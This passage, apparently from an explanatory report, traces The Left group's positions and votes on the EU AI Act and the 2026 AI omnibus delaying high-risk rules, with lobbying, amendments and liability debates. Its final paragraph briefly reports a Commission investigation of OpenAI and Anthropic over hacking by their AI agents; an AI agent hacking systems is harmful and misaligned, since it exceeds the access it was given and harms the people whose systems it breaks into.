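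The Left's objection is hardest to answer on the border provisions, which a yes vote also endorsed. The Greens could fairly say that the Act added safeguards on facial recognition, where there had been few, but it added almost none on migration forecasting, and some of the law's supporters preferred that. The far-right Identity and Democracy group voted for the Act by 41 to 1, with 11 abstentions. Its speaker, Jean-Lin Lacapelle, welcomed the defeat of what he called the left's scandalous proposals, and his first example was the attempt to ban AI that predicts illegal border crossings.

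## What has the group said about Big Tech's influence and the delay of the Act?

The Left has argued that the largest US technology companies had too much say over the AI Act. In an episode of the group's podcast, *Look Left*, Cornelia Ernst discussed the law with Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying in Brussels. In its description of the episode, The Left wrote that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft "descended upon Brussels" when Parliament tried to rein them in. It called the result "a rush job" that put profits over people. Konečná made the same two complaints, about haste and profit, before the final vote of March 2024.

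### The fight over general-purpose models in 2023

The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models. A company selling a recruitment tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, but the company that trained the underlying model might have had no duties. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while Parliament was still working on its amendments, and MEPs decided to regulate the models as well. Their June 2023 position would have required developers to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, document their models and register them in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training.

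US companies had lobbied on this question before ChatGPT was released. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself. Google and Microsoft also wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that used a model for risky purposes. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

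European companies objected too. More than 150 executives, including some from Siemens and Renault, signed an open letter in June 2023 warning that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. The French start-up Mistral, then a few months old, wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves. One of its advisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for model developers, with no penalties at first, instead of the binding rules Parliament wanted.

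The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules but made them strictest for the largest models. Every developer must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, though open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*. The Commission's guidelines set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for counting as a general-purpose model.

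Corporate Europe Observatory based its case on records of lobby meetings and documents it had obtained from EU institutions. It found that most of the meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry. The meetings are evidence that companies had better access than their critics, but not that they changed the text. Position papers are better evidence of influence because they can be compared with the law. The companies had opposed binding duties on models and the Act contains some, so by that measure they were only moderately successful.

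The podcast description also leaves out the European side of the lobbying. The governments of France, Germany and Italy did more than any chief executive to put Parliament's rules for AI models in doubt. France and Germany had national developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that such start-ups had helped Big Tech by making its demands look European. Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, which embarrassed people who had presented the company as Europe's alternative to the Americans. But the sum was small and the deal came after the compromise, so it does not show that Mistral had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf.

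Mistral's supporters had a reasonable argument. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for large and small companies, so strict rules could strengthen the American companies that The Left wanted to restrain. A developer also cannot foresee everything that customers will do with a general-purpose model. But a small European company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot test it properly without information from the model's developer. If the law had exempted models, such companies would have carried more of the burden. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations sensibly addressed the worry about start-ups by sparing most of them the heaviest duties.

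### The group after the 2024 election

The Left grew from 37 members to 46 at the June 2024 election. By June 2026 it had 45 and was the seventh-largest of eight groups, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. La France Insoumise became its largest national party, with nine MEPs. The main newcomer was Italy's Five Star Movement, with eight. Five Star had governed Italy with the far-right League and later with the centre-left, so its political history differed from that of the mostly socialist and communist parties in the group.

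The group had lost both of its negotiators on the AI Act. Ernst left Parliament, and Konečná won re-election but now sits as a non-attached member. Clare Daly and Mick Wallace, two of the group's most outspoken critics of surveillance, lost their seats. Damien Carême, who had voted against the Act as a member of the Green group, joined The Left.

In November 2025, a week before the Commission published its plan to simplify EU digital law, Leïla Chaibi of La France Insoumise was preparing a written question about the influence of US technology lobbies on the plan, according to Stieffatre in *European Parliament up in arms over Commission’s plan*. About thirty MEPs from The Left, the Greens and S&D were to co-sign it. S&D had also sent the Commission a scathing letter, the Greens accused it of going back on existing law, and leading Renew members asked it to withdraw anything contrary to fundamental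 rights.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl later gave some evidence on Chaibi's question. They reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta had met far-right groups in Parliament more often in the run-up to the proposal, and that the proposal closely matched the companies' demands. The match may reflect lobbying, but the French and German governments also supported simplification, and a shortage of technical standards would have created pressure for a delay even without lobbying.

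### How the AI omnibus became law

The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025. Under the original Act, the high-risk rules were due to apply in two stages, in August 2026 and August 2027. The Commission wanted them to start only once it had confirmed that the supporting standards were ready, with later fallback dates in case they never were. The IMCO and LIBE committees, which again led jointly, thought this left companies unsure when the rules would apply, and set fixed dates instead.

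Parliament also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent. Users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, had generated such pictures of women and minors, and the Commission had opened an investigation in January 2026. Parliament's version would have exempted providers with effective safeguards.

The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The trilogue stalled at the end of April after twelve hours of talks. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), the Greens' negotiators blamed the EPP and Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, saying the EPP cared more about exempting industry from the Act than about banning nudifiers. This is one side's account of closed talks,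 but the deal reached on 7 May did include an exemption for machinery.

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. That was six days before the first set of high-risk rules would have applied.

| Rule | Original date | Date under the omnibus |
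|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring, policing and migration | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under a regulator's supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 |
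| Ban on nudifiers and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

Some of the changes are permanent. Companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, known as "small mid-caps", get concessions that the Act had reserved for smaller firms, such as simpler documentation. The Commission can limit the Act's application where a product law already contains similar AI requirements, to avoid duplication. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write AI safety requirements into machinery law.

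The omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office more power over AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities stay in charge where police, border agencies, courts or banks are involved, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

### The group's amendments and votes

The committees adopted Parliament's position on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The European Parliament's roll call lists six members of The Left among the nine opponents: Chaibi, Carême, Konstantinos Arvanitis, Pernando Barrena Arza, Özlem Demirel and Luke Ming Flanagan. Konečná, now outside the group, also voted against. Gaetano Pedullà of Five Star voted in favour.

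The group then tabled five amendments in plenary, all of which failed. The European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026) lists the article each amendment targeted but not the amendments' wording.

| Amendment | Subject of the provision | For–against–abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | 90–522–16 |
| 104 | Real-world testing of AI in products such as vehicles (deletion) | No count |
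| 105 | Grace period for high-risk systems already in use | 76–542–15 |
| 106 | Extra time to mark AI-generated content (deletion) | 67–540–33 |
| 107 | New start dates for the high-risk rules | 66–552–18 |

The two deletions are easy to interpret. One would have removed a new route for testing products outside the laboratory, and the other would have held generative AI companies to the original deadline for marking their output. The remaining three amendments are less clear. Amendment 107, for example, might have kept the August 2026 date or only shortened the delay.

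Only 37 members of The Left took part in the final vote that day, so if turnout was similar for amendment 107 a few minutes earlier, at least 29 of the 66 votes in favour came from outside the group. The amendment still fell far short of passing. The S&D and Renew members who had attacked the leaked proposal in November were evidently unwilling to contest the dates.

Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The Left cast 25 of the votes against, and no member of any group to the right of S&D opposed the text. All eight Five Star MEPs voted in favour, as did Anja Hazekamp of the Dutch Party for the Animals, who had also supported the Act in 2024. Three Greek MEPs elected for Syriza abstained.

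Two members later corrected their votes for the record, which does not change the official result. Kathleen Funchion of Sinn Féin had meant to vote for the text and Arvanitis against it. With those corrections, the group's tally was 10 for, 25 against and 2 abstentions.

The Greens voted 38 to 7 in favour, with 3 abstentions. Markéta Gregorová, who was negotiating on the omnibus for the Greens, voted in favour. She was one of the Pirates who had rejected the AI Act in 2024.

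On 2 June the committees approved the trilogue deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). At least two of the six Left members who had opposed the text in March therefore did not vote against the deal.

The final vote on 16 June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. In The Left, 8 members voted for, 31 voted against, 2 abstained and 4 did not vote. The group therefore cast more than half of the votes against, a slightly larger share than in the vote on the Act itself. The Greens and S&D again voted mostly in favour. Most members of the three groups furthest to the right, which had backed Parliament's position in March, abstained.

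The roll calls do not record why members voted as they did. The same text contained both the nudifier ban and the delay, so the Five Star members may have wanted either or both. An opponent could have supported the ban and still voted no because of the delay.

### Was the delay justified?

The argument for delay began with the lack of technical standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, for instance, but leaves it to these standards to explain how to test for that. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, both the company and the regulator have to guess whether a system complies.

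Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications* reported that the Commission had also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Arba Kokalari, the EPP's co-rapporteur, said companies needed to know whether the rules applied to them. She did not want to "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products".

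This was a good argument for some delay, given how little time remained before August. It is less convincing as a defence of the Commission, which proposed the delay in November 2025 and then added to the uncertainty by missing its own deadline for the guidelines. The 16-month delay to the high-risk duties harms the people they protect, including job applicants, people under police investigation and migrants. For the last two groups, the Act offered these duties in place of most of the bans The Left had sought.

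*The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi and two other organisations, argued that the Commission should never have proposed the omnibus. They feared that a successful shortcut would encourage lobbyists to reopen other laws in the same way. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, criticised the lack of a full impact assessment and of the required public consultation. PISM also expected the changes to benefit large American companies more than European ones, which is close to the suspicion behind Chaibi's question.

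Missing standards do not explain the machinery exemption, which changes which law applies as well as when. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the trade union leaders Ståhl and Romani (2026) gave the example of a forklift truck with AI-controlled emergency braking. If the system fails to recognise a person, the driver may have no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into machinery law, and until then manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards voluntarily. The exemption will do little harm if the Commission meets that deadline with requirements as strict as the Act's, but its record on the guidelines is not encouraging.

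### Liability and enforcement since June 2026

The next argument is about liability, the subject of one of Parliament's 2020 resolutions. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. When Parliament debated global AI rules on 22 October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba of S&D called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wanted a liability law that also covered the development and testing of AI. Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough, although the omnibus she had steered through Parliament had just postponed a central part of it.

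By then the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their AI agents, an early test of how it will use its powers over model developers. Agius Saliba and van Sparrentak spoke for groups that had voted for both the Act and the omnibus, so their demands are not evidence of what The Left wants on liability or enforcement.
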